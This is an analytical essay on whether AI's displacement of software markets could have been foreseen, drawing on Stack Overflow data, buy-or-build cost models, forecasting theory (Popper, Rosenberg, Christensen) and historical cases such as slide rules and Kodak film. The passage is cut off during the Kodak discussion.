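# Whether AI's Displacement of Software Markets Could Have Been Foreseen

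## What it would mean to foresee the end of a market

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code have affected the markets for software and online services very unevenly since the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from 112,934 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. Yet American businesses increased their investment in packaged software from $278.6 billion in 2022 to $334.6 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Commentators have predicted ruin for both Stack Overflow and packaged software. How far anyone could have known in advance that AI would affect them so differently depends on what the end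 of a market is and what counts as having foreseen it.

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is used across much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that AI meets all three conditions, though the argument relies more on description than on measurement. Forecasting the effects is hard because such technologies are seldom developed to replace a particular product. Electric power ended most of the household ice trade, but only through the refrigerator, which other people developed decades after the first power stations.

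Displacement here means that an existing product loses demand because a new technology meets the same need another way. The term applies to products and the firms that sell them, not to workers. An invalidated market is the extreme case, in which every seller loses nearly all demand for the product.

### Products, firms and categories

People who say that a technology "killed" something may mean that a product lost its users, that a company failed, or that a whole category of goods vanished. These often happen separately. Stack Overflow's question site has lost nearly all its new questions, but the company behind it is still in business. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community as saying that the public site is only one part of the business, which turned some years ago towards selling to large companies. The speaker has an interest in saying so, but the distinction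 is sound. Commodore, a maker of home computers, went bankrupt in 1994 while the market for personal computers was growing fast. Less often, a whole category vanishes. Pocket calculators replaced slide rules in the 1970s, and no slide-rule maker could escape by making a better slide rule.

A forecast that "Stack Overflow is finished" would therefore be right about the website but, so far, wrong about the company. Only the market for slide rules fits the definition of an invalidated market.

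### How a general technology removes demand

In the simplest case, the technology does the task itself. Someone who already pays for an AI assistant asks it to reword a paragraph and cancels their subscription to a separate paraphrasing tool. This is hard to see from outside because no rival product has to appear. When Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, they found no new ones after February 2025 that passed their screening. They note that a general assistant could cover some of the same work without anyone publishing a tool, and that their study does not measure this.

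Customers may also make their own version. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and revise software over many steps, have made this much cheaper to attempt. Malo and colleagues set out the comparison for one customer and one piece of work over *T* months. The customer has reason to build when

$$B + V + M + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t + m_t) + \lambda F + \Delta < \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t + I + A + S$$

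On the left, *B* is the cost of writing the software, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *M* is the cost of switching to it. Monthly hosting and maintenance costs are *h* and *m*, λ*F* is the expected cost of failures, and Δ allows for things that are hard to price, such as trust. On the right, *p* is the vendor's monthly price, *I* is the cost of connecting the product to other systems, *A* is the cost of administering it, and *S* is the cost of being locked in to the vendor.

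The cost of writing software can mislead anyone trying to predict when customers will stop buying it. In an invented example, a department of 40 people pays $15 a head each month for a screen recorder, or $21,600 over three years. Writing a replacement used to cost $60,000, and an agent cuts that to $3,000. But checking the replacement and moving over to it cost $5,000, hosting and repairs cost $14,400 ($400 a month), and expected failures add $2,000. Building still costs $24,400 in total, so the department keeps buying despite the twentyfold fall in the cost of writing the code. If hosting and repair costs then fall by half, the total drops to $17,200 and the department builds.

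*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) emphasizes the cost of software after its initial development, which a common rule of thumb puts at 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost. Klotz concludes that customers are most likely to build simple utilities and the custom applications that set their business apart, and to keep buying regulated and mission-critical systems. Klotz therefore considers the "SaaSocalypse", the predicted collapse of software as a service (SaaS, software that customers rent by subscription over the internet), overstated for most categories. However, the analysis is conceptual, and the works behind the rule of thumb date from 1980 to 2002, when people did all the maintenance. Klotz also lists agents that monitor running applications and repair faults as an emerging capability. If that capability matures, costs after initial development could fall too.

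A type of product can lose its paying customers but keep its users if a firm bundles a free equivalent with something they already have. Microsoft did this to Netscape in the 1990s by including its web browser with Windows, and in 1998 Netscape stopped charging for its browser. Browser use kept growing, so anyone who measured demand by use would have missed the loss of paying customers.

AI can also shrink a software market by reducing the number of users. Much business software is priced per user, or "seat". If AI lets a company do the work of 100 customer-service staff with 60, the company needs 40 fewer licences, and the seller loses 40 percent of its revenue from that account even though nothing has replaced its product. The seller can, however, change how it charges. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of software pricing, predicts that most established software companies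 will keep their subscriptions or platform fees and add a metered charge for AI. If they do, revenue need not fall in step with headcount.

The least obvious route is for AI to cut off the channel that brought customers in. The company behind Tailwind, a free toolkit for styling web pages, makes its money from commercial products that users discover while reading the toolkit's documentation. AI systems now apply the toolkit for people who never open those pages. Willison (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Adam Wathan, as saying that the documentation is "the only way people find out about our commercial products", that traffic to it has fallen about 40 percent since early 2023, and that revenue is down by close to 80 percent, even though the toolkit is more popular than ever. Revenue has fallen much more than traffic, which suggests that lost readers are not the only cause. AI systems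 can also write the kind of ready-made page components that Tailwind sells, so the first route may apply here too.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models this mechanism. Developers pay to create a program before they know how good it will be, then release it openly if the rewards from direct users (reputation, consulting work, sales) exceed the cost of sharing it. AI lowers the cost of creating software, which encourages new projects, but it also takes away direct users. In the model, the loss of direct users outweighs the lower creation cost when users switch quickly to AI as it improves and developers earn only from direct contact. If only professional developers use the AI and final users still interact with programs directly, more and better projects appear. The same advance in AI can therefore shrink or enlarge a market, depending on who uses it and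 how sellers get paid.

Several of these routes can operate at once, and existing vendors have the technology too. Klotz notes that vendors use the same AI to release features faster and to make it harder for customers to leave. Malo and colleagues list vendor adaptation, in which the buyer stays for the reliability, data or support, alongside the ways a vendor can lose a customer.

### The four parts of a forecast

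A displacement forecast can include four things: what the technology will do, which market it threatens, when the displacement will happen, and who will lose how much. Most predictions include only one or two of these.

A forecaster in 2015 might have predicted that by 2020 software would transcribe ordinary speech as accurately as a human typist, and that the firms selling typed transcripts would lose 90% of their revenue.

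| Part | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software matches a typist on ordinary speech | It does | Right |
| Target | Sellers of typed transcripts lose business | They do | Right |
| Date | By 2020 | In 2024 | Wrong |
| Outcome | Revenue falls by nine tenths | It falls by a quarter, because courts and hospitals pay for a person to check the text | Wrong |

Whoever made the forecast could fairly claim to have foreseen the end of the market. But an investor who bet against the transcript firms in 2015 would probably have lost money, and a typist who left the trade that year gave up at least nine years of work. Which errors in a forecast matter depends on how someone meant to use it.

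A forecaster with good judgement on each part of the forecast will still usually get at least one part wrong, because the chances of error compound. Suppose the forecaster has an 80 percent chance of being right about the capability, a 70 percent chance of being right about the target given that, and then a 50 percent chance each for the date and the outcome. The chance of getting all four right is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 14 percent. Malo and colleagues organise their evidence in a similar way, as links that can fail separately: agents become more capable, people build more software, more of it competes with paid products, and customers switch. They find strong movement in the early links but mixed evidence on whether customers switch, which is the link that decides whether a market shrinks.

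### Hindsight and the choice of cases

After a market disappears, its end tends to look obvious. This is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning of it than it seemed beforehand. In an early demonstration, psychologists asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes that occurred.

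*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, separates three levels of the bias, which the Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Knew It All Along…Didn’t I?’* puts in plain words: a distorted memory of one's earlier opinion ("I said it would happen"), a belief that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and a belief that one could personally have foreseen it. The causes listed in *Hindsight Bias* include selectively recalling whatever fits the known result and mistaking how easily one now understands an event for how likely it was at the time.

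Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 36.7 percent between 2017 and 2022, which makes it easy to forget that nobody in 2022 knew how steep the decline would become. We can check the reasoning behind a forecast by applying it to a market that survived. The claim that companies will stop buying software because AI can write code sounds as compelling as the claim that programmers will stop asking questions because AI can answer them. Yet up to 2025 companies had not stopped buying software, and packaged software's share of American private software investment had risen from 46.3 percent in 2022 to 49.6 percent.

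Selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended, causes a similar distortion even when people remember events accurately. Suppose that 10 of 100 markets collapse, and that a cheap substitute appeared beforehand in 9 of those 10. A historian who studies only the collapses will conclude that cheap substitutes are a very reliable warning sign. But if one also appeared in 31 of the 90 markets that survived, then only 9 of the 40 markets with a cheap substitute collapsed, or fewer than one in four. That is still higher than the overall rate of one in ten, so the sign is informative, but it is much weaker than the collapses alone suggest.

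Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products before searching for alternatives, so as not to collect only the cases that had gone viral. This matters because the conclusion can depend heavily on which example is chosen. On Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software, yearly installations of the programming tool Postman more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. By 2026, Bruno, a free alternative, had reached 54 percent of Postman's yearly installations, which on its own would suggest that displacement was well under way. AppFlowy, a free alternative to the note-taking product Notion, had reached only 2.4 percent of Notion's. These figures count installations by Mac users who agree to share data, not paid seats, so they are weak evidence about revenue.

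### A fair test

To credit anyone with foresight, we need a dated statement, written before the event and definite enough to be proved wrong. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* gives a good example, predicting that per-seat pricing will remain important for many established SaaS products. It counts the prediction as false if more than two companies in a named group of ten publicly retire seat pricing for their AI offerings. Malo and colleagues set dates but are looser about thresholds. Their threshold for 2028 is clear enough, since surveys by then should test whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing paid vendors has risen above 18.6 percent. For 2031, they expect that if building or switching has become a real option for customers, exposed vendors will be under strain in seat numbers, prices, packaging or revenue. Strain in any one of these would fit the prediction, and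 they don't specify how large it must be, although it helps that they require a comparison with less exposed vendors.

A prediction can come true without showing skill, so it also needs to be compared with a rival forecast, which can be very simple. Investment in packaged software grew by 13.9 percent in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Someone who assumed two more years of growth at that rate would have predicted about $362 billion for 2024, some 8 percent above the true figure, while someone who assumed no growth after 2022 would have been 17 percent too low. A forecast of collapse would have been less accurate than either. Predicting slower growth would have been more accurate than both, but that prediction could have come true because of interest rates or anything else that slowed business spending.

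Finally, the score has to include false alarms as well as misses. In the example of the 100 markets, a forecaster who predicted collapse wherever a cheap substitute appeared would have missed one collapse and raised 31 false alarms. A forecaster who predicted no collapses would have raised no false alarms but missed all ten. Which record is better depends on who is using the forecast. A lender with money in all 100 markets might accept many false alarms, but the owner of a sound business who sold it because of one would not. A prediction also needs a deadline, because without one the forecaster can always say the collapse is late, and nobody can ever count the false alarm.

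## Theoretical arguments about whether such effects can be predicted

A fair test shows whether a forecast was right, but not whether anyone could have gotten it right except by luck. Some philosophers and economists have argued that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do to existing markets, however good their data. Others think warning signs appear years ahead.

### Popper on future knowledge

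The philosopher Karl Popper made a very general argument against such foresight in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism was Popper's name for the belief that scientific laws allow people to predict the course of history, and Marxism was the main target. The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
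3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The premise that knowledge influences history is hard to dispute in the case of technology. The household ice trade, for example, ended because people learned how to build refrigerators.

The premise that nobody can predict knowledge is more open to question. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason, which is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this falls short of a logical proof, and offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

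According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the short argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has any of it now. A teacher might similarly tell students that they will fail some exam questions because they can't know the answers they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that big surprises are likely, but only as a conjecture from experience, which is a weaker claim than Popper's.

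The article also mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. This matters more for displacement, because a displacement forecast rarely requires knowing what a discovery will be. In 1950 a doctor could have judged it likely that someone would find a polio vaccine within ten years, without knowing which preparation would work. But a doctor who was sure that researchers would later prove a killed-virus vaccine effective should already have believed that it was. Popper's argument therefore rules out knowing the particular solution in advance, but not estimating the probability that some solution will meet a known need.

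That probability may be unreliable, because forecasters usually base it on trends, which Popper distrusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered laws universal, while a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He argued that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions, but an economy does not meet them. His argument is a serious warning for anyone extending a curve by 15 years. But a forecaster who gives a probability of 70 percent has already allowed for the trend to break, and a long enough record of such forecasts will show whether the allowance was about right.

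Popper also accepted conditional predictions, which state what will follow if something else happens. Much of what people want to know about displacement has this form. Someone could have predicted that if software ever answered programming questions instantly and for free, fewer programmers would post them on a website and wait for a reply. They would not have needed to know how to build the software.

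The argument applies equally to predictions of stability. A forecast that a market will still exist in 20 years assumes that nobody will find a much better way to meet the same need, which is also a claim about future knowledge.

### Technologies that depend on their users

The path of a general-purpose technology can be uncertain even without scientific surprises. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; final version 1995) models such a technology as a core product that many other industries build on. Improvements to the core make research in those industries more profitable, and the new uses they invent increase demand for the core, which gives its maker more reason to improve it. Better computer chips, for example, made new kinds of electronic equipment worth designing, and sales of the equipment paid for better chips. Each party's investment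 partly benefits the others, so each tends to invest less than would be best for the group.

A small invented example shows why this can lead to more than one future. A firm sells a new battery, and bus operators and ferry operators are each deciding whether to redesign their fleets around it in place of diesel engines. Redesign costs each industry $10 million. With the present battery, it would save that industry $6 million. If both industries redesign, the battery maker earns enough to develop a better battery, and each industry saves $15 million instead. The net gains, in millions of dollars, are:

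| | Ferry operators redesign | Ferry operators wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bus operators redesign | Buses +5, ferries +5 | Buses −4, ferries 0 |
| Bus operators wait | Buses 0, ferries −4 | Buses 0, ferries 0 |

If both industries wait, neither gains by moving alone. If both redesign, neither gains by going back. Both situations are stable, and the makers of diesel engines lose two markets in one of them and none in the other. A forecaster who knew every cost and every engineering fact still could not say which would happen, because that depends on what each industry expects the other to do. If bus operators put the chance that the ferries will redesign at *p*, they go ahead when

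$$15p + 6(1-p) > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{4}{9}$$

A confident forecast that everyone believed could therefore ruin the diesel makers, and a gloomy one could save them.

The outcome is uncertain, with two stable possibilities, only while redesign costs more than the $6 million an industry saves by redesigning alone and less than the $15 million it saves when both redesign. If the cost fell to $5 million, each industry would gain by redesigning whatever the other did, and the diesel makers' loss would be easy to predict. Forecasters should therefore do better where a customer can benefit from the new technology without waiting for anyone else. For example, it should be easier to predict whether programmers will take their questions to a chatbot, which they can do on their own, than whether a hospital will replace a records system that laboratories, insurers and suppliers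 connect to.

### Why inventors misjudge their own inventions

Even the people closest to an invention have often been wrong about its uses. Nathan Rosenberg collected many examples in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it for private messages, and did not think of broadcasting. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of the computer, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if the logic of a machine for solving differential equations also suited a machine for making department-store bills.

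One reason for such mistakes is that the first version of a technology is usually very poor. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a huge room and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he was nearly right about the computers of the time. He failed to foresee how much they would improve. Experts can make the same mistake about engineering. In 1940 a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, too much to be practical. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

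An invention may also need another invention before it is much use. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to telephone communication. Lasers became important to telephony only when engineers could combine them with good optical fibre. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000. A 1981 book on the telecommunications industry, which Rosenberg calls excellent, did not discuss fibre optics. Fibre unexpectedly damaged the prospects of satellites during the 1980s, so anyone who had predicted in the 1970s that satellites would replace undersea cables would have been right about the growth in traffic but wrong about the technology.

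An old technology often improves after its rival appears. Between 1850 and 1880, after the iron steamship arrived, shipbuilders gave wooden sailing ships faster hulls and labour-saving machinery that cut crews by two-thirds. Gas lamps also improved most just after the electric light bulb appeared. Rosenberg admits that the timing may be coincidence. But if competition does prompt such improvements, a forecaster who compares the new product with the current version of the old one will predict displacement too early.

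People also tend to see a new technology as an addition to the system they know. In the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of railways as feeders for the canals. Western Union, the telegraph company, agreed in 1879 to leave the telephone business if Bell would stay out of telegraphy. Its managers knew the telephone worked but did not see which market it threatened.

For technologies such as the laser and the computer, Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty", because decision-makers had no probabilities that were even slightly informative. This claim goes beyond the evidence, which Rosenberg describes as anecdotal. The economist Luc Soete, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, asked whether historians notice certain technologies because their effects were surprising. Soete also pointed out that the uncertainties differ by field, since drug research is largely trial and error, while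 successive generations of computer chips have followed a fairly straightforward path.

The examples also concern new uses more than lost markets. Rosenberg observes that neither the laser nor electricity was an obvious substitute for anything existing. The gas turbine was an obvious substitute for the piston engine, so the committee of 1940 knew what it might replace and was wrong only about its capability. Simply expecting more of every invention would not have helped either. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also commented on the paper, noted that people half a century earlier had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s.

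### Uses that nobody can list

Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, argue that prediction faces a more basic problem than a shortage of information. Scholars of business strategy often picture an entrepreneur as searching a landscape in which every point is a possible product and its height is the profit. This picture assumes that all the possibilities already exist and that the only difficulty is having too many to check. Felin and co-authors argue that it cannot account for the novelty that keeps emerging in the economy. They call this the "frame problem", a term from AI research for the difficulty of specifying in advance everything that might turn out to matter.

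Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody can list all its uses, because some depend on objects and purposes that do not exist yet. This makes it hard to assign probabilities to what a new technology will do, since no one has a full list of the possible outcomes, as a gambler does for the six faces of a die.

Forecasters can often predict displacement without listing every way it could happen. They can ask, for example, whether a given product will lose nine-tenths of its paying customers by 2035. The answer is yes if that happens for any reason, including one nobody has imagined. Forecasters still have to guess how much probability to allow for unimagined causes, but they can base that guess on how often similar products have failed in the past.

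Felin and colleagues do rule out a complete list of the markets at risk. In 2021, someone listing the businesses that AI threatened could easily have included translation agencies and still not thought of Tailwind, a company that found its customers through its documentation. A forecaster who works from such a list will miss some collapses, however carefully they judge the markets on it.

In *Technology*, Felin and Singell try to explain how people find useful combinations of existing technologies when the number of possible combinations is astronomically large. They argue that inventors experiment on the basis of a theory about a problem rather than sampling combinations at random. If so, the problems that well-funded inventors are working on give some indication of which products are in danger, even though most of the inventors' attempts will fail.

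### Needs and warning signs

Needs usually last longer than the products that serve them. Families still wanted photographs of their children after Kodak's film business collapsed. A forecaster can therefore start with an existing product and ask what people use it for and what else might do the same job more cheaply. This is a much shorter task than listing everything a new technology might do.

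Mokyr's comment on Rosenberg makes the serious objection that necessity is neither sufficient nor required for invention. Some needs remain unmet despite frantic effort, and others, such as music for joggers before Sony's Walkman, hardly seem to exist until a product meets them. Knowing a need therefore lets us predict what a capability would threaten if it arrived, but tells us little about whether it will arrive. It can at least rule out some possibilities. Mokyr notes that a 300-pound insect, if a mutation ever produced one, would not survive. Similarly, a substitute that costs far more than most customers will pay is unlikely to displace existing products, however well it works. The supersonic airliner Concorde, for example, flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars.

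Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed more specific warning signs in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his theory of disruptive innovation, established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers until the products exceed what most buyers can use. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper, which the established firms' best customers do not want. The established firms willingly give up the bottom of the market because it earns them the least. By the time the newcomer has improved enough to serve the more demanding customers too, the established firms have few other customers to turn to. Small American steel mills that melted scrap, for example, began with reinforcing bars, the least profitable product, and later moved on to structural beams and sheet steel.

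The theory even suggests how to estimate a date. Suppose that the newcomer's product has 40 percent of the performance that mainstream customers need, that it improves by 25 percent a year, and that their needs grow by 5 percent a year. It will be good enough after

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.4)}{\ln(1.25/1.05)} \approx 5.3 \text{ years}$$

If it improves by 15 percent a year instead, it will take about ten years. A forecaster who correctly foresaw the threat could therefore still get the date wrong by five years because of a modest error in estimating the rate of improvement.

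Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 examples from Christensen's books and asked experts on each industry whether the example had four features: the established firms were steadily improving their products, they had improved them beyond what customers needed, they could have responded but didn't, and they floundered as a result. Only seven of the 77, or 9 percent, had all four.

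This standard is demanding because a case fails if any one feature is missing, and the experts knew how the events they judged had turned out. But they found that products had outrun customers' needs in only a minority of the cases. That finding is damaging because a forecaster would look for this sign in advance. The check also favors Christensen in one respect, since he chose all 77 cases as examples of disruption and there were no undisrupted markets for comparison.

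Defenders of the theory reply that people apply it too loosely. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, published a few months after King and Baatartogtokh's article, Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald wrote that disruption is a process by which a smaller company challenges established ones, and that the challenger may fail. On that reading, an incumbent's survival is not evidence against the theory. But a theory that allows either side to win is less useful for predicting the outcome.

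Raynor had already offered a better defence in *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011). It reports experiments in which business students tried to predict which new ventures backed by the chipmaker Intel would survive. Students who used the theory predicted more accurately. Predicting results that one does not know is a much fairer test than explaining old cases. Still, Raynor was Christensen's co-author, and the survival of a new venture is different from the end of an established market.

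Christensen's best-known forecast failed. In June 2007, shortly before the iPhone went on sale, he told *BusinessWeek* that, based on his theory, he expected Apple not to succeed with it. The iPhone was a better and more expensive phone, aimed at customers whom Nokia and the other leading makers had strong reason to compete for. According to the theory, established firms usually win such contests. Nokia's phone business collapsed within a few years. Christensen and co-authors later explained that the iPhone had been an ordinary improvement among smartphones, and that its later growth came from disrupting the laptop as the main way to reach the internet.

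This explanation has some merit. Apple opened its App Store only in 2008, and the programs that other companies wrote for the phone made it far more valuable, much as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account. But the explanation relies on a new target chosen after the result was known, and the forecast about phones was still wrong. If forecasters may choose afterwards which market a product was disrupting, they can make almost any success fit the theory.

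### Organisations and dates

A capability can exist for years before it displaces anything. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They contrast this view with that of many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligence to overcome these limits and produce a century of progress in a few years. They also contrast it with the view of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

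Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, a fourfold improvement, the total falls only from twelve years to nine. Someone who forecast AI's progress perfectly but forgot the trials would be badly wrong about when patients get the drug.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, forecasters must predict both when the technology will work and when organisations will have changed enough to use it. The delay between the two can be long, but parts of it may be easier to predict than the invention. For example, the electric age began in the early 1880s, but the share of American factories using electric power was only 25 percent in 1910 and reached 75 percent by 1930. According to Rosenberg, owners were reluctant to abandon usable buildings laid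 out for steam, so older industries switched as their factories wore out. Forecasters can look up the age of a factory, just as they can look up the length of a software contract or the usual duration of a clinical trial.

The same history shows how the delay can mislead. The early adopters of electricity were mostly new industries building their first factories, so they had nothing to rearrange. Likewise, an established company's slowness to reorganise may not protect its market, because customers can move to a younger company in the meantime. Soete doubted that the 40 years electricity needed were a guide to computers, since the price of computing had fallen faster. The obstacles can also change. Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster, perhaps with computer simulations, and when such a reform happens depends on politics.

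The delay also varies between customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where mistakes endanger people, adoption can lag decades behind invention. Someone using a chatbot at home needs nobody's approval. The same capability could therefore draw away a consumer market's customers within two or three years and leave hospital software almost untouched for twenty. The 2026 essay offers little evidence for its claim about pace, because it announces a new research organisation and presents the claim as part of a worldview. The claim can still be tested, and it would be in doubt if hospitals or banks replaced their central systems within a year or two of AI becoming able to do the work. The rapid loss of questions at Stack Overflow does not contradict it, because programmers could switch one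 at a time.

### Which parts of a forecast the arguments affect

Popper's argument concerns capability. It rules out knowing the particular discovery in advance, but not estimating the probability that one will come. Rosenberg's point about primitive first versions also concerns capability. Missing complements and old habits of thought make the target hard to see, and improvements in the old technology delay the date. Felin and colleagues also address the target. By their argument, a forecaster can name some threatened markets but never all of them. Starting from needs helps identify the target, provided the capability arrives.

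Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account applies to predictions of the target, the date and the outcome, because whether and when an industry adopts a technology can depend on what it expects other industries to do. Christensen's theory applies mainly to the target and the outcome, and can be used to predict the date only if the new product's rate of improvement is already known. Kapoor and colleagues address the date. None of these arguments provides a way to calculate how much revenue the losers will lose.

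## Historical cases of vanished product categories

Theory allows for both foresight and surprise, so it helps to look at products that did disappear. Four questions apply to each: did people already know about the new technology, had anyone predicted that it would replace this product, was the predicted date right, and did knowing change the result? The best evidence is a document written before the event, but several famous stories about these products rest on what someone remembered decades later.

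### Slide rules

A slide rule is a ruler with a sliding strip in the middle, marked so that each number's distance from the end is proportional to its logarithm. Adding two lengths therefore multiplies two numbers. *When Slide Rules Ruled* (Stoll, 2006) reports that engineers used slide rules to design the Hoover Dam and the Boeing 707, although standard models gave only about three digits of precision and left the user to place the decimal point.

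Keuffel & Esser (K&E), founded in 1867, was one of the largest American makers of slide rules. A popular story holds that K&E marked its centenary by commissioning a study of the future, which predicted domed cities and three-dimensional television but not the electronic calculator. K&E made its last slide rule in 1976.

The story is hard to trace. Surface Area's *The Era of the Slide Rule* repeats it without a source. The columnist Andy Kessler told it in the *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage that The Glittering Eye's *Nostalgia for the Future That Wasn’t* reproduces. Kessler had read it in *Megamistakes*, Steven Schnaars's book on failed forecasts, published in 1989, 22 years after the study. Neither Surface Area's account nor Kessler's passage quotes the study or says who wrote it. The story may well be true, but a report on life in 2067 could have left out calculators because nobody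 had asked about them, and that would not be a prediction that slide rules would survive.

Surface Area adds that the calculator was invented a year after the study, which is wrong. According to a timeline by the Old Calculator Museum, single-user electronic calculators reached engineering and accounting firms in the early 1960s, and they had already begun to reduce slide rule sales. James (2015), in *Research notes on slide rule production and sales volumes*, cites the records of Hemmi, a Japanese maker in the same business group as the calculator company Sharp. Hemmi sold a million slide rules in 1963. In 1964 it began to notice desktop calculators taking sales, and its volume fell about 10 percent a year until a sharper fall in 1971. At that rate it would have been selling fewer than 480,000 by 1970, before anyone could buy a pocket calculator that did trigonometry. James calls the notes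 conjectures and reports that experienced observers find the million figure surprisingly high, but the decline matters more here than the starting level.

K&E seems to have been watching other slide-rule makers. In the best contemporary document, a set of figures given to a committee in 1969, K&E's product manager put the American market at 260,000 slide rules in 1967, with K&E holding 38 percent and Pickett 23 percent. James suspects that the figures leave out cheap plastic models, since another maker, Sterling, remembered selling a million in its best year.

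A forecaster who studied only the customers would have been just as badly misled. James and two other collectors estimate American sales in year *t* from the number of science and engineering students who graduated four years later:

$$T_t = c\,S_{t+4}$$

With *c* set at 3, to allow for students who dropped out and buyers who were not students, the 294,000 graduates of 1971 imply sales of almost 900,000 in 1967. The multiplier is a guess, but anyone who used this method at the time would have expected a decade of strong sales, because the number of engineering students was growing.

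In 1967 people knew about the technology but not its future price. *Slide Rules for Computer Programmers* points out that the first pocket calculators only added, subtracted, multiplied and divided, so they posed no immediate threat to the slide rule. Hewlett-Packard's HP-35, which had the functions engineers needed, cost $395 in 1972. Four years later Texas Instruments released the TI-30 at $24.95, 94 percent less. Mechanical Engineering's *Input Output* (2014) treats that release as the end of the slide rule. Gordon Moore had forecast steadily cheaper and denser chips in 1965, so a careful reader at K&E could have guessed that prices would fall, but hardly that they would reach $25 by 1976.

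After that the slide rule market collapsed quickly. A Pickett representative told the Associated Press in 1976 that industry sales had fallen 75 percent between 1973 and 1975. Yet one person remembered a Pickett salesman saying in 1972 that sales were "better than ever". The makers gave up one after another between 1972 and 1978, according to Following the Rules' *Years 1970-1979*. K&E gave its last slide rule to the Smithsonian Institution in July 1976. Sterling sold 24,000 in 1980 and then stopped.

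Hemmi had several years' more warning than K&E appears to have had, but it still lost its slide-rule sales. Even the earliest warning could only have given the makers time to find something else to sell, because it could not have kept people buying slide rules.

### Photographic film

Kodak dominated amateur photography for a century and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Its records are far better than those the slide-rule makers left, and they contradict much of the usual account of its decline.

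In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, completed a prototype of the first portable digital camera. He later described the managers' reaction as "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it". The quote appears in an article by the consultant Chunka Mui, reposted by Global News Siliguri as *How Kodak Failed* (2018). *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, based on company archives and written by the historians Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), gives other reasons for not selling the camera. Managers doubted that customers wanted to see photographs on a television screen, the resolution was low, and the cost was high. Kodak also patented the camera, so it did not keep the invention secret.

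Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) report in *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, an earlier draft of their history, that by 1978 Kodak was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Film sales began to fall in 2001, and digital cameras outsold film cameras in 2002. The forecast was very accurate about the technology, the product it would replace and the date, especially for one made more than twenty years ahead. But the paper does not give the forecast's wording or any probability, and a company that makes forecasts for decades is likely to make some good ones. Other Kodak forecasts were worse. George Fisher, its chief executive from 1993, admitted that "we thought that digital would come fast". He expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year.

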